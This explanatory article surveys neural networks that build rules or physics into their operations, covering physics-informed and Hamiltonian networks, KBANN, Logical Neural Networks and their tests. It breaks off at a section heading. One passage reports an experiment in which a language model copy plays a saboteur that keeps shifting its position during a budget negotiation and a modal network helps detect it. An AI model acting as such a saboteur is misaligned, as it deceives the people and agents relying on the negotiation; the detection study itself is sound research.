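# Neural networks with rules or physics built into their operations, and what this does for interpretability

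## What it means to build rules or physics into a network

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many small units called neurons or nodes. A typical neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed curve called the activation function. The result becomes an input to further neurons. A network's computation graph is the chain of operations that turns its input into its output. Training sets the weights. A loss function measures how far the outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples. The gradient of that loss shows which way to adjust each weight to reduce the loss, and the training program adjusts the weights this way thousands or millions of times.

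A neuron deep in an ordinary network computes a weighted sum of other weighted sums, and nothing in the design ties that number to a concept people can name. Anyone who has the weights can print out every multiplication, but the printout is of little use for understanding the network. Much interpretability research tries to work out what the neurons in a trained network do. In a different approach, designers choose the operations before training, so that one node computes a logical AND, another a sine, and another a step in an equation of motion. Proponents expect that people will be able to inspect how such a network decides, and that its predictions will respect whatever structure the designer put in.

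### Where the knowledge sits

Systems that combine neural networks with symbolic knowledge, meaning rules, facts or equations that people can write down, are usually called "neuro-symbolic AI". *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (Hamilton and Ali, 2025), a review of methods for forecasting machine failures, sorts these systems by how the neural and symbolic parts fit together. In a nested system, one part calls the other as a subroutine. For example, the Go program AlphaGo runs a symbolic tree search that calls neural networks to evaluate positions. In a cooperative system, the modules take turns, and the errors of one inform the next. Both types keep a symbolic program outside the network, whereas a compiled network has the symbolic knowledge built into it.

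Node-level compilation builds knowledge into the operations that a network's nodes perform, so that it applies to every prediction. Loss-level compilation adds a penalty to the training objective for breaking a rule. Training pushes the weights towards fewer breaches, but the trained network keeps only the rule's effect on its weights. Hamilton and Ali's remaining category, tensorization, embeds symbols in vectors. For example, the designer might give the word "Mary" one vector and the role "subject" another, and multiply the two to record that Mary is the subject of a sentence. Ordinary linear algebra can then work on the structure, but the vectors grow quickly as structures get deeper.

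The computer scientist Henry Kautz listed six types of neuro-symbolic system in one of the most cited classifications. In the type he calls "Neuro_Symbolic", symbolic rules become templates for structures within the network. Node-level compilation fits this type, but only loosely, because a template may determine only how a network starts out. In *Neural=Symbolic*, a set of slides from IBM Research, Riegel (2021) added a seventh type for Logical Neural Networks, which have one neuron for each part of a logical formula, reasoning that the network and the formulas are a single model rather than two that communicate.

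These categories overlap. Logic Tensor Networks, which represent objects as vectors and logical predicates as functions of those vectors, are "Neuro_Symbolic" in Riegel's slides and tensorization for Hamilton and Ali. *From Statistical Relational to Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) places them among the methods that use logic as a soft penalty. All of these descriptions are accurate, since the design uses vectors and trains them with a logical penalty. The label is less useful for judging the two claimed benefits than whether the rule still helps compute the output after training. *Informed Machine Learning* (2019) draws a similar distinction in terms from learning theory. Rules in the "hypothesis set" limit which functions the network can represent, while rules in the learning algorithm affect only which of those functions training picks.

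### One spring, two networks

Physics gives the clearest illustration. Take a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k. Its position x obeys the equation m·x″ + k·x = 0, where x″ is the acceleration. A physics-informed neural network, a design that Raissi and colleagues introduced in 2019, can take the time as its input and return a predicted position. Its loss has two parts:

loss = (average squared error on the measured positions) + λ × (average of (m·x″ + k·x)² at chosen times)

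The number λ sets how heavily the loss penalizes violations of the equation. Training minimizes the total loss, and the minimum may well be at a point where the network violates the equation slightly everywhere, or badly at time points outside the chosen set. The finished network's predictions are not checked against the equation.

A Hamiltonian neural network, which computes motion from a learned energy, takes the position q and the momentum p and returns a single number H. The program then differentiates H to get the motion: dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q. For the spring's true energy, p²/2m + kq²/2, these formulas give a velocity of p/m and a force of −kq. The program applies the same formulas to any H the network returns, so the motion has this form even when the weights are random. Its accuracy still depends on training, because random weights give the wrong energy. By contrast, nothing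 makes a physics-informed network with random weights satisfy the spring equation, even roughly.

Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, describe this as the difference between encouraging compliance and enforcing it. A penalty permits trade-offs and cannot by itself ensure compliance on future inputs. They also describe how a rule can be enforced without compiling it into the network. A separate program, called a "shield", can check each proposed output or action against a formal specification and block or repair any that violate it. Because a shield can also provide a guarantee, a designer who chooses node-level compilation needs a reason beyond the guarantee, such as wanting to train the rules and the rest of the model together by gradient.

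Penalties can also work well in practice. Hamilton and Ali report work by Ren and colleagues, who added the laws of thermodynamics as penalties when they trained a network to spot faults in a chiller plant. The false positive rate fell by 77.4% compared with a standard network of the same type, and the fault detection rate rose by 14%. A penalty can also express almost any equation, including one with friction, whereas the basic Hamiltonian form suits only closed systems.

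### AND for numbers between 0 and 1

Unlike the spring, logical rules pose a problem for gradient training. In classical logic a statement is either true (1) or false (0), so the output of an AND jumps from 0 to 1 when its last input turns true, and a jump has no useful gradient. Designers therefore use real-valued logic, also known as fuzzy logic, in which a statement's truth is a number from 0 to 1. The formula for AND must give the classical answer whenever the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, but the designer can choose how it behaves in between. *Logical Neural Networks* (Riegel, Gray and colleagues, 2020) lists three common options.

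| Logic | x AND y | 0.9 AND 0.8 | Ten statements, each 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(x, y) | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Product | x · y | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, x + y − 1) | 0.7 | 0 |

Gödel's AND is as true as its least true input. The product form multiplies the inputs, as if they were probabilities of independent events. Łukasiewicz's form adds up how far each input falls short of 1 and subtracts the total from 1, with a minimum of 0. For inputs of 0.9 and 0.8, the three forms give similar results of 0.8, 0.72 and 0.7. The results diverge as a rule gains conditions. If ten conditions are each 0.9 true, Gödel's form gives 0.9, the product form gives about 0.35, and Łukasiewicz's gives 0.

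If one event has a probability of 0.9 and another 0.8, the probability that both occur depends on how the events are related. It is 0.72 if they are independent, and in general it can be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.8. Łukasiewicz logic gives the lower end of that range and Gödel logic gives the upper end. Riegel's slides describe a variant of Logical Neural Networks that uses both, so that its upper and lower limits on truth are also limits on probability. To interpret a value of 0.72 beside a node, a person therefore has to know which logic the designer chose.

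The choice of AND also affects training. The minimum passes a correction only to the smaller input, while the product corrects both. Łukasiewicz's AND corrects both inputs equally, but when they sum to less than 1, the output is flat at 0 and training gets no signal. It is attractive because it is nearly a neuron already, made up of a sum, a constant and a cut-off. Weighted Łukasiewicz logic multiplies each input's shortfall from 1 by a weight, so AND becomes 1 − w₁(1 − x) − w₂(1 − y), cut off at 0 and 1. With weights of 1 and 0.5, inputs of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.8, because the second input's shortfall counts for half.

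### Networks that start out as rules

The first artificial neurons acted as logic gates. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a unit that adds up inputs of 0 or 1 and switches on when the sum passes a threshold. Riegel shows how the thresholds produce the gates: p + q > 1.5 is AND, p + q > 0.5 is OR, and (1 − p) + q > 0.5 is "p implies q". Later researchers gave the inputs adjustable weights and replaced the sharp threshold with a smooth curve. These changes made training possible, but a neuron with arbitrary weights need not correspond to any logic gate.

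In *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1994) described KBANN, a system that translates an expert's if-then rules into a network and then trains that network on examples. They credited earlier authors with translating rules into neural structures, and claimed the idea of training the resulting network as their own contribution.

To encode the rule "A holds if B, C and D hold and E does not", KBANN gives each of the links from B, C and D a weight of 4, the link from E a weight of −4, and the unit for A a threshold of 10. When all the conditions are met, the weighted sum is 12, two above the threshold, and the smooth activation curve gives an output of 0.88. If any one condition fails, the sum drops to 8 and the output to 0.12. The algorithm then adds links with weights close to zero, so that training can learn conditions the expert left out.

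At this point the network gives the same answers as the rules, but it may not after training. Suppose training raises the weights from B, C and D to 6 and leaves the threshold at 10. Any two of the three now add up to 12, which is enough to switch the unit on as long as E is false. The unit now requires at least two of the three instead of all three, but its label in the expert's diagram is unchanged.

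KBANN did well as a classifier. One of its test problems was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that precede genes, among 53 promoters and 53 other sequences. The expert's rules alone recognised none of the promoters. With 80 training examples, KBANN's error rate was 7.5%, against 14.2% for FOCL, a program that revises the rules directly. But Towell and Shavlik wrote that "the concepts KBANN learns are incomprehensible to humans", and noted that training ignores the symbolic meaning of the initial network. Riegel and colleagues identify the same weakness when they contrast their own design with KBANN, whose neurons need not keep behaving as logic gates.

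How far the units drift from their original meanings has to be measured. In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik extracted rules from trained KBANN networks with a method that assumes that training does not much shift the meaning of the units and that each unit stays close to 0 or 1. They examined their trained networks and found that both assumptions held. The method looks for rules of the form "at least N of these M conditions hold", which is exactly the form that the change of weights above produces. From a promoter network of about 3,000 links they obtained a short list of rules, and on new examples the extracted rules were at least as accurate as the networks. The drift was therefore tolerable on two DNA problems, but nothing in the design guaranteed this.

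Drift is also likely to be greater where the expert knows less. Training can change the conditions of KBANN's existing rules but cannot add new rules, as *Connectionist Theory Refinement* points out, and accuracy on new cases suffers when the expert's rules are incomplete. Towell and Shavlik reported that the network instead changes an existing rule until it also covers the missing one, which makes the network very hard to read. As a partial remedy, they let users mark a rule as definitional, and training then left its weights alone. This fixed the gate behaviour of those units, but the network could learn nothing about them.

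KBANN accepts only if-then rules and works from conditions to conclusions. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning and Learning with Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (Tran and d'Avila Garcez, 2023) translates any formula of propositional logic, the logic of whole statements joined by "and", "or", "not" and "if", into a network called a Logical Boltzmann Machine. The network has two layers of units and an energy function that assigns a number to every combination of their values. The translation rewrites the formula as a list of alternatives, at most one of which can be true at a time, and gives each alternative a hidden unit. For example, "if a then b" becomes "either a and b, or not a". For each combination of a and b that satisfies this formula, the lowest energy over the hidden units' values is −ε, where ε is a constant between 0 and 1. For the one combination that violates it (a true, b false), the lowest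 energy is 0.

Tran and d'Avila Garcez proved that this correspondence holds in general. A user reasons with the network by fixing the statements whose truth is known and sampling values for the others to find combinations with low energy. This works in both directions, so "not b" leads to "not a". In one experiment the network found all the satisfying assignments of a class of large formulas after searching less than 0.75% of roughly a billion possibilities, though purpose-built logic solvers remain more efficient. The proof covers the weights that the translation sets, but it no longer applies if later training on data changes them freely, which is the same difficulty that KBANN has.

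### What the designer fixes in advance

Hamilton and Ali group Logical Neural Networks, logic gate networks, equation learners and Hamiltonian networks under node-level compilation. The grouping is fair, but these networks differ greatly in how much knowledge is built into them.

Sometimes the designer writes the rules. For example, an engineer might build in the rule "if the bearing is hot and vibrating, it is failing". Training may adjust how much each condition counts, but the rule itself comes from the engineer and could be wrong.

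In other designs, the designer fixes only the kinds of operation. The nodes of a Neural Reasoning Network compute AND and OR, and the data determine which nodes connect to which. In the logic gate networks of Petersen and colleagues, training picks the gate at each node. Martius and Lampert's equation learner builds a formula from a set of mathematical functions. The designer gives such a network no information about the problem. Its output has the form of a rule or an equation, and deserves about as much trust as the data behind it. The word "knowledge" can mislead here. The Deep Expert Network for diagnosing bearing faults, one of the systems in Hamilton and Ali's review, is named for statistical features such as the Fourier transform and the moving average, and they note that its "expert knowledge" does not consist of rules from human experts.

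A Hamiltonian network has the form of its equations of motion built in. The designer specifies that the motion follows from some energy function, and the function itself is learned in training. An ordinary neural network represents that function, and its internals are as opaque as those of any other.

### Four meanings of "interpretable"

Researchers use the word "interpretable" for several properties that need not occur together. Hamilton and Ali separate interpretability, where a model's structure and parameters have a clear meaning, from explainability, where a person gets understandable reasons for an individual prediction. Riegel and colleagues say that people can interpret their networks, audit the chain of inferences behind an answer, and control the model by adding logical constraints. Marra and colleagues also ask whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes the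 computation the model actually performed. These accounts suggest four questions about a compiled network: whether its nodes have meanings, whether a person can follow a decision, whether the explanation is faithful, and whether people can edit the network's knowledge.

A network's decisions can be hard to follow even when every node has a meaning. In a network of 100,000 logic gates, each gate has an exact meaning, but no one could trace a decision through them by hand. Marra and colleagues call neuro-symbolic models interpretable by design only if the complexity of the symbolic reasoning is bounded and the neural and symbolic parts give the symbols the same meaning.

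An explanation can be easy to follow and still be unfaithful. A common technique is to train a small decision tree to imitate a complicated model, then show people the tree. Hamilton and Ali warn that such a stand-in may misrepresent the model, especially where the model's decision boundaries are complex. An explanation can also be faithful to only part of a system. If a neural network turns a photograph into symbols and explicit rules then turn the symbols into a decision, the rules faithfully explain how the symbols led to the decision, but not how the network arrived at the symbols.

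Editing requires more than reading does. Marra and colleagues describe users who correct a wrong intermediate symbol and so improve the prediction that depends on it, but this works only if the rest of the system uses the symbol as its label suggests. In a freshly translated KBANN network, an expert could change one rule and predict the effect. After training, the unit labelled with that rule may be doing something else, and the same edit could have effects the expert did not foresee.

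Hamilton and Ali credit node-level networks with interpretable decision paths, rules that people can inspect and edit, and predictions that respect known physical structure, but a single network may not have all three. For example, a Hamiltonian network can respect the structure of mechanics without providing a readable path from input to output, while a Neural Reasoning Network can have such a path but contain no physics.

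## Logical Neural Networks: one neuron for each part of a formula

Riegel and colleagues designed Logical Neural Networks (LNNs) to prevent the drift that training can cause in KBANN's units. They match every neuron to one element of a logical formula and limit how far training can change what that neuron computes.

### From formula to network

Every logical formula has a syntax tree, which shows how its parts combine. In the rule "if the bearing is hot and vibrating, it is failing", an AND joins the leaves "hot" and "vibrating". An if–then, the root of the tree, joins the AND to a third leaf, "failing". An LNN has one neuron for each of these five elements, connected as they are in the tree. If an engineer adds the rule "if the bearing is failing, it is noisy", the network gains only two neurons, one for "noisy" and one for the new if–then. Both rules connect to the existing neuron for "failing",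 so a conclusion from one rule can serve as evidence in the other.

A NOT neuron returns 1 − x. The other neurons compute weighted sums, where no weight w can be negative:

AND = f(β − Σ wᵢ(1 − xᵢ))

OR = f(1 − β + Σ wᵢxᵢ)

(x → y) = f(1 − β + wₓ(1 − x) + w_y·y)

In the simplest version, f cuts the result off at 0 and 1, which gives weighted Łukasiewicz logic. The bias β sets how hard the operation is to satisfy. When β and all the weights are 1, the operations follow the ordinary Łukasiewicz formulas.

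Changing the bias β can turn one operation into another. With two inputs and unit weights, the AND formula gives x + y − 1 when β is 1, and x + y, which is the Łukasiewicz OR, when β is 2. If training could set β freely, a neuron labelled AND could end up computing OR.

### Truth bounds

Each neuron stores a lower and an upper bound on how true its statement is. A single value of 0.5 could mean either that a statement is half true or that there is no evidence about it. With two bounds, a half-true statement has both at 0.5, while a statement without evidence starts with bounds of 0 and 1. Many earlier systems treated a missing statement as false.

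To interpret the bounds, the user picks a threshold of truth α, greater than ½ and at most 1, which defines four main states.

| State | Lower limit | Upper limit | Example at α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | α or more | α or more | 0.92 and 1 |
| False | 1 − α or less | 1 − α or less | 0 and 0.05 |
| Unknown | 1 − α or less | α or more | 0 and 1 |
| Contradiction | above the upper limit | below the lower limit | 0.8 and 0.4 |

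Other pairs of limits fall between these states. For instance, a statement with limits of 0.6 and 0.95 is more true than false, and further evidence could still make it True.

Riegel and colleagues proved a theorem about the variant that combines Łukasiewicz and Gödel logic, in which truth bounds are also probability bounds. If at least one assignment of probabilities fits all the starting bounds, the final bounds on any statement contain every probability the statement can have under such assignments.

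The theorem allows the bounds to be wider than necessary. For example, "x or not x" always has a probability of 1, but if x has a probability of exactly 0.5, the OR neuron returns bounds of 0.5 and 1. It takes the larger of its inputs' lower bounds, which is 0.5, and adds their upper bounds, which gives 1. The range is this wide because the neuron receives only the bounds on its inputs, with no information that one input is the negation of the other. The theorem does not apply if the starting bounds contradict each other.

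### Reasoning up and down the tree

An LNN reasons in two alternating passes. The upward pass works from the leaves to the root and computes the bounds of each formula from the bounds of its parts. The downward pass works from the root to the leaves, starting from how true the whole formula is supposed to be and computing what this implies for each part.

Suppose a rule x → y has a truth value of at least 0.9 and x has a truth value of at least 0.8, with β and all the weights at 1. The truth value of the rule is 1 − x + y, cut off at 1. For this to reach 0.9 when x is at least 0.8, y must be at least 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. In classical logic this step is modus ponens, which infers y from x and "if x then y".

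Now suppose someone observes that y is at most 0.3. Solving the same inequality for x gives x ≤ 1 − 0.9 + 0.3 = 0.4, which is modus tollens, the inference from "not y" to "not x". But x already has a lower limit of 0.8, so its limits have crossed and the network detects a contradiction. The limits of y have crossed too, with a lower limit of 0.7 and an upper limit of 0.3. In the upward pass, the rule's upper limit falls to 1 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.5, below its lower limit of 0.9. The gap is 0.4 in all three neurons. The crossed limits show that the rule and the two observations are inconsistent, but not which of them is wrong.

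If the passes continue, later calculations use the crossed limits and the gaps grow. The next upward pass computes the rule's lower limit as 1 − 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.3, which the cut-off reduces to 1. Riegel and colleagues therefore describe an option in which inference stops at the first contradiction and training corrects the parameters before the error spreads.

Each pass can only raise a lower bound or reduce an upper one. Since the bounds cannot go past 1 or 0, they cannot oscillate or keep moving by any fixed amount. The team used this to prove that in propositional logic the bounds come as close as desired to their final values in finite time. The proof does not extend to first-order logic, which has variables and the words "all" and "some", because inference there can keep introducing new objects. For example, a rule that every number has a successor would create new entries forever.

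The passes can converge without finding everything that follows from the rules. Suppose "x or y", "if x then z" and "if y then z" are all fully true. In classical logic, z must then be true. In Łukasiewicz logic, x and y must add up to at least 1, so one of them is at least 0.5, and so is z. But the passes leave z's limits at 0 and 1, because neither x nor y has a lower limit above 0 on its own.

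A user can still get the classical answer by adding "not z" as a fact. The passes then set x and y to 0, which contradicts "x or y". However, this method can miss contradictions. The statements "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y" cannot all be true in classical logic, but all four are fully true in Łukasiewicz logic when x and y are 0.5, so an LNN with unit weights finds no contradiction. Its neurons give the classical answer when their inputs are clearly true or false, but nothing forces an unknown statement to be either.

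Complete methods of proof do exist for these logics. *Foundations of Reasoning with Uncertainty via Real-valued Logics* (Fagin, Riegel and Gray, 2020) gives axioms for propositional real-valued logic, including weights, from which all and only the statements that logically follow can be derived. *New foundations of reasoning via real-valued first-order logics* (Badia and Noguera, 2022) extends the result to first-order logic and to modal logic, the logic of "necessarily" and "possibly". These results apply to the logics themselves and do not make the upward and downward passes complete.

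### Training on contradictions

The training loss has two parts:

loss = (ordinary prediction error) + Σ max(0, lower limit − upper limit)

The second part adds up the gaps at all neurons whose limits have crossed. In the example above, it comes to 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. Rules and facts that contradict each other therefore produce a gradient, so an LNN can learn without labelled examples. Riegel and colleagues also let users set a target for any neuron inside the network, since each has its own meaning.

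Training may adjust the weights and biases and, if the user allows it, the bounds on facts and rules. Lowering the rule's lower limit from 0.9 to 0.5 removes the contradiction penalty but weakens the engineer's rule. Lowering the limit on x from 0.8 to 0.4 also removes the penalty, but it discounts an observation. Because the penalty disappears either way, the user has to decide which facts and rules training may adjust.

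Users can also add formulas solely to penalise unwanted conclusions. Such a formula becomes contradictory whenever the network draws the unwanted conclusion. Its weights must stay fixed, because training could otherwise reduce the loss by switching the formula off.

### What it costs to keep an OR neuron an OR

To stop an OR neuron from drifting, Riegel and colleagues impose two constraints on its weights and bias. One true input must be enough to make the output true, even if all the other inputs are 0. And if all the inputs are false, the output must be false. With inputs at the edge of the true and false ranges, the constraints are:

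1 − β + αwᵢ ≥ α, for every input i

1 − β + (1 − α)Σwᵢ ≤ 1 − α

By the first constraint, each weight is at least (β − 1 + α)/α, so n weights add up to at least n times that. By the second, the weights add up to at most (β − α)/(1 − α). Both can hold only if

n ≤ α/(1 − α) × (β − α)/(β − 1 + α)

Because α is greater than ½, the last fraction is below 1 however large β becomes, so an OR neuron must have fewer than α/(1 − α) inputs.

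At α = 0.9 this means fewer than 9 inputs. Eight inputs work with β = 7.3 and every weight at 8. One input at 0.9 then gives 1 − 7.3 + 7.2 = 0.9, and eight inputs at 0.1 give 1 − 7.3 + 6.4 = 0.1, so both constraints hold exactly. With nine inputs, no choice of weights and bias satisfies them. The maximum is 2 inputs at α = 0.7 and 98 at α = 0.99. The limit vanishes only at α = 1, where a statement counts as true only at exactly 1. The same limits apply to AND, since "x and y" is the negation of "not x or not y". A designer can build a wider OR from several smaller ones, but with weights the grouping of inputs can affect the result.

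The constraints also stop training from dropping a condition. At α = 0.9, no weight can fall below 8/9, even if its input is irrelevant. Riegel and colleagues first relax this with slack variables, extra parameters that let a weight break its constraint for a penalty, but they object that these parameters are hard to interpret and encourage overfitting. Constrained training also needs special optimisation methods instead of ordinary gradient descent.

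### Fitting the curve to the weights

Their alternative leaves the weights free and changes the activation curve whenever the weights change. For an OR neuron, the program computes the weighted sum s = Σwᵢxᵢ and draws straight lines between four points:

| Weighted sum s | Output | Meaning of the point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | all inputs fully false |
| (1 − α) × sum of the weights | 1 − α | upper edge of False |
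| α × largest weight | α | lower edge of True |
| sum of the weights | 1 | all inputs fully true |

Riegel and colleagues call this a tailored activation function. With two weights of 1 and α = 0.9, the False region ends at s = 0.2 and the True region begins at s = 0.9. A single true input therefore gives a true output, and two false inputs give a false one. Ordinary gradient descent works, a weight can fall to 0, and the curve has none of the cut-off version's flat stretches.

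The number of inputs is still limited, but less strictly. The edge of False has to come before the edge of True, so the sum of the weights divided by the largest weight must be less than α/(1 − α). If the weights are equal, this is the same limit as before, 8 inputs at α = 0.9. An input with half the largest weight counts as only half an input, so a neuron can have many inputs with small weights.

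With equal weights, the tailored function gives classical results for classical inputs. Riegel and colleagues write that this holds by construction, but it fails when the weights differ enough. For example, suppose an OR neuron has weights of 1 and 0.2, again at α = 0.9. If the first input is fully false and the second fully true, s is 0.2 and the output is about 0.18, whereas an ordinary OR would give 1. In general, a fully true input makes the output true by itself only if its weight is at least α times the largest weight in the neuron.

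In the supplement to their paper, they acknowledge this behaviour and argue that an unimportant input should have little influence. That is a reasonable choice for a classifier, but it weakens the claim that each neuron keeps its logical meaning. A person who sees "OR" in the diagram also has to check the weights to know whether the neuron behaves like an OR. In teaching slides from Arizona State University, the lecturers ask whether weights on the operators change the meaning of the prior knowledge. With a tailored activation function, the weights can change it, but the neuron still never turns false inputs into a true output, whereas a drifting KBANN unit might.

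### Rules about many objects

A rule such as "friends of smokers smoke" applies to every pair of people. A first-order LNN still has one neuron for each part of the rule, but each neuron keeps a table of truth bounds with one row for each combination of objects. "Smokes" needs one row per person, and "is a friend of" needs one row per pair. A rule with k variables over N objects can need N^k rows. With four variables, that is 4,096 rows for eight people, which is manageable, but a trillion rows for a thousand people.

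Riegel and colleagues reduce the memory and computation needed by storing only some of the rows. The program can leave out combinations about which nothing is known, work backwards from a query to find the relevant objects, and first update the rules closest to the query. The resulting bounds are still correct, but they may be looser than those from a full computation. Each shortcut also risks missing a proof, because a long chain of reasoning may need a row that looked useless at the start.

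An LNN's speed depends on the type of computation as well as the amount. *Towards Efficient Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2024) reports measurements of seven neuro-symbolic systems, including LNN, on ordinary processors and graphics cards. Moving data in and out of memory typically limited the speed of the symbolic steps, while arithmetic limited the neural steps. The symbolic steps could be the bottleneck for the whole system. Graphics cards get their speed from large matrix multiplications, so they help an LNN less than they help an ordinary network.

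### What the original tests measured

In their 2020 paper, Riegel and colleagues ran three tests of reasoning and consistency, none of which measured how well a trained LNN predicts new cases.

The first, "smokers and friends", is a small standard problem with facts about which of eight people smoke, have cancer or are friends, and five plausible rules, such as "smokers get cancer" and "friendship is mutual". In a second version, the team added three rules that another program had induced from the same data. That program builds Markov logic networks, which attach a weight to each rule and derive probabilities from the weights. The eight rules produced 121 contradictions, 117 of them at two of the induced rules. Training ran for 100 rounds, with a loss that favored consistency, closeness to the original facts and tight bounds.

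Training removed all the contradictions by loosening rules and facts. With five rules, "friends of smokers smoke" ended with a lower limit of 0.65. This is more informative than the result from a Logic Tensor Network, which gave the same rule a satisfaction score of 96% although some of the facts contradict it. But the induced rules also weakened good ones. The lower limit on "friendship is mutual" was 0.96 with five rules. With eight, it fell to 0.82, or to 0.51 when training could also change the weights inside the rules. This weakened the network's conclusions about individual people. The facts include that a is a friend of b, but the lower limit on b being a friend of a fell from 0.63 to 0.23. The test shows that training can restore consistency, but it included no independent check on whether training weakened the right rules.

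The second test used the Lehigh University Benchmark (LUBM), a synthetic database about university life with 14 standard queries. The data for one university contain 102,707 facts, and the rules about students, courses and degrees were turned into an LNN of 257 nodes. The bounds settled after three or four rounds of upward and downward passes (the paper gives both figures). The network then answered all 14 queries with 100% precision (no wrong answers) and 100% recall (no right answers missed). Stardog, a conventional reasoning program, did the same. Two other programs also returned no wrong answers, but their average recall was 72% and 78%. On one query they found 5,916 of the 7,790 answers.

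The result confirms that an LNN can carry out ordinary logical inference on a fairly large set of facts, but it does not show an advantage over a good conventional reasoner. A follow-up test with a faulty rule comes closer to showing one. The team changed the rule about where people get their degrees so that it named a person instead of a university, and added a correct rule that no person is a university. Conventional reasoners typically stop at such an inconsistency until someone corrects it. In the LNN, the bounds crossed at the faulty rule, the program reduced that rule's weight, and the network again answered all 14 queries perfectly. However, the test involved only one simple error, and the team had supplied the rule that exposed it.

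The third test used problems from TPTP, a library of more than 22,000 problems for automated theorem provers. Riegel and colleagues took the 937 first-order problems in the common-sense reasoning section and removed every one with functions, such as "the mother of x", or with equality, because LNNs supported neither. Only 25 problems remained, less than 3%, and the team lists all of them at difficulty level 1 on a scale that runs to 100. The LNN proved all 25 within seconds. However, the filter removed most of what makes the library's problems hard, and 79% of the library's first-order problems use equality. The test is therefore weak evidence for the team's larger claim that the design includes classical theorem proving as a special case.

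Without equality, an LNN must treat different names as different objects. Evans and Blanco (2022), in *Extending Logical Neural Networks Using First-Order Theories*, removed this restriction by adding the laws of equality as ordinary formulas, such as that everything equals itself and that if a = b and b = c then a = c. They also added a law for each predicate, so that whatever is true of an object under one name is true under its other names. In their demonstration, the network is given that Aggie is a dog and that Aggie and Fruton are the same animal, and the aim is to prove that Fruton is a dog. Evans and Blanco also showed how to rewrite functions as relations, but they implemented only equality and did not rerun the theorem-proving test. The extension requires no change to the neurons, which is a strength of the design, but the law about a, b and c has three variables, so its table grows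 with the cube of the number of objects.

### Later uses

The most developed recent extension, *Modal Logic Neural Networks* (Sulc and Naddour, 2025), adds modal logic. It keeps the truth bounds, the two passes and the contradiction penalty, and adds a set of "worlds". A world can be a moment in time or what one person believes, and each statement has separate truth bounds in each world. A table of numbers between 0 and 1, called the accessibility relation, records how much each world matters to each other world. A statement is necessary in a world if it is true in every world that matters to that world, and possible if it is true in at least one of them. Training can learn this table, which is new, and people can then inspect the same table that the network uses to compute its answers.

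In one of their four tests, six copies of a language model negotiated a budget, and one copy was a saboteur that kept shifting its position. A separate language model scored how strongly each message supported and contradicted the statement that the budget was fair. Sulc and Naddour used the two scores to set the lower and upper limits, so a copy that contradicted itself had a lower limit above its upper one. When the saboteur was subtle, the system identified it in 12 of 15 runs, while a language model that only read the transcript identified it in 3. When Sulc and Naddour removed the logical part, the scoring model alone identified the saboteur in 13 of 15 runs, so the gain came from the language scores. The logical part added a table of how far the copies trusted each other, which a person can trace back to particular messages.

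The other tests had similar results on accuracy:

| Test | Modal network | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting jet engines close to failure (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) | 0.980 | 0.988 for logistic regression |
| Putting five shuffled sentences in the right order | 32.7% fully correct | 33.0% for a language model with 7 billion parameters |
| Colouring a network so that neighbours differ | 29 of 30 solved | 18 of 30 without the modal operators; 29 of 30 for a graph neural network |

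The modal operators clearly helped in the colouring problem, but a graph neural network, which also has the connections between nodes built in, did equally well. Sulc and Naddour conclude that the benefit may come from relational structure in general.

They could check a learned relation against the truth in only one experiment, a variant of the colouring problem. They hid a graph with 16 nodes and showed the network 60 valid colourings of it. The learned relation included all 11 of the graph's connections and no false ones. In the other tests, a person can read the learned relation but can only judge whether it looks plausible. The analyst still has to choose the worlds and the formulas, and Sulc and Naddour warn that training may not be able to repair a poor choice.

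The abbreviation "LNN" can also refer to a different design, the "Logic Neural Network", in which each neuron learns one of 16 logic gates. *A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning* (2025) judges that design, not Riegel and colleagues', unpromising for general reasoning.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Diagnosis Prediction through Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, wrote five sets of rules for diagnosing diabetes and let an LNN learn the weights and thresholds. They used data from 768 Pima women and kept 20% of it for testing. One rule set predicts diabetes if a patient has a family history and is above a certain age, or if six measurements, including glucose and body mass index, all exceed their thresholds. It was 80.5% accurate on the test set, compared with 77.0% for a random forest, the best of the conventional methods.

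That comparison is less reliable than it looks. The LNN's 80.52% is 124 correct answers out of 154 test patients. No whole number of patients out of 154 gives the random forest's 76.95%, but 591 out of all 768 does, so the two methods were probably not tested on the same patients. The gap is only five or six people in the test set, and the 80.52% is the best of five attempts. Another rule set, which required family history, insulin and age all to be high, found only 2 of the 55 diabetic patients.

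The learned thresholds are also harder to read than they seem. For a condition such as "glucose is above the threshold", Lu and colleagues multiply the measurement by a smooth step, f × σ(f − θ), where f is the measurement, θ the threshold and σ an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. On a scale from 0 to 1 with a threshold of 0.5, a measurement of 0.4 gives 0.19 and one of 0.6 gives 0.31, so crossing the threshold makes little difference. The output cannot exceed 0.73 for any measurement and threshold on this scale. Under Riegel and colleagues' constraints, an AND with six conditions needs α to be above 6/7, or about 0.86. None of the six conditions could then count as True, so the guarantee about how an AND treats true inputs would never apply. Doctors can see the rule and its weights, as Lu and colleagues say, but they would be wrong to read each condition as a yes-or-no test.

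Lu and colleagues list their reliance on expert rules as a limitation, because experts can be biased and some diseases have no established rules. Riegel and colleagues left learning new rules to future work. *Neural Reasoning Networks* (2024) presents a related design that learns its rules from data.

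## Neural Reasoning Networks: learning readable rules from tables of data

A hospital or bank that has no rules to give a Logical Neural Network may still have a table of data, with a row for each person and columns for the measurements and the outcome. To learn rules from the table, a program has to choose which conditions to combine in each rule. These choices are discrete, so there is no gradient to follow.

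### Filling in a template

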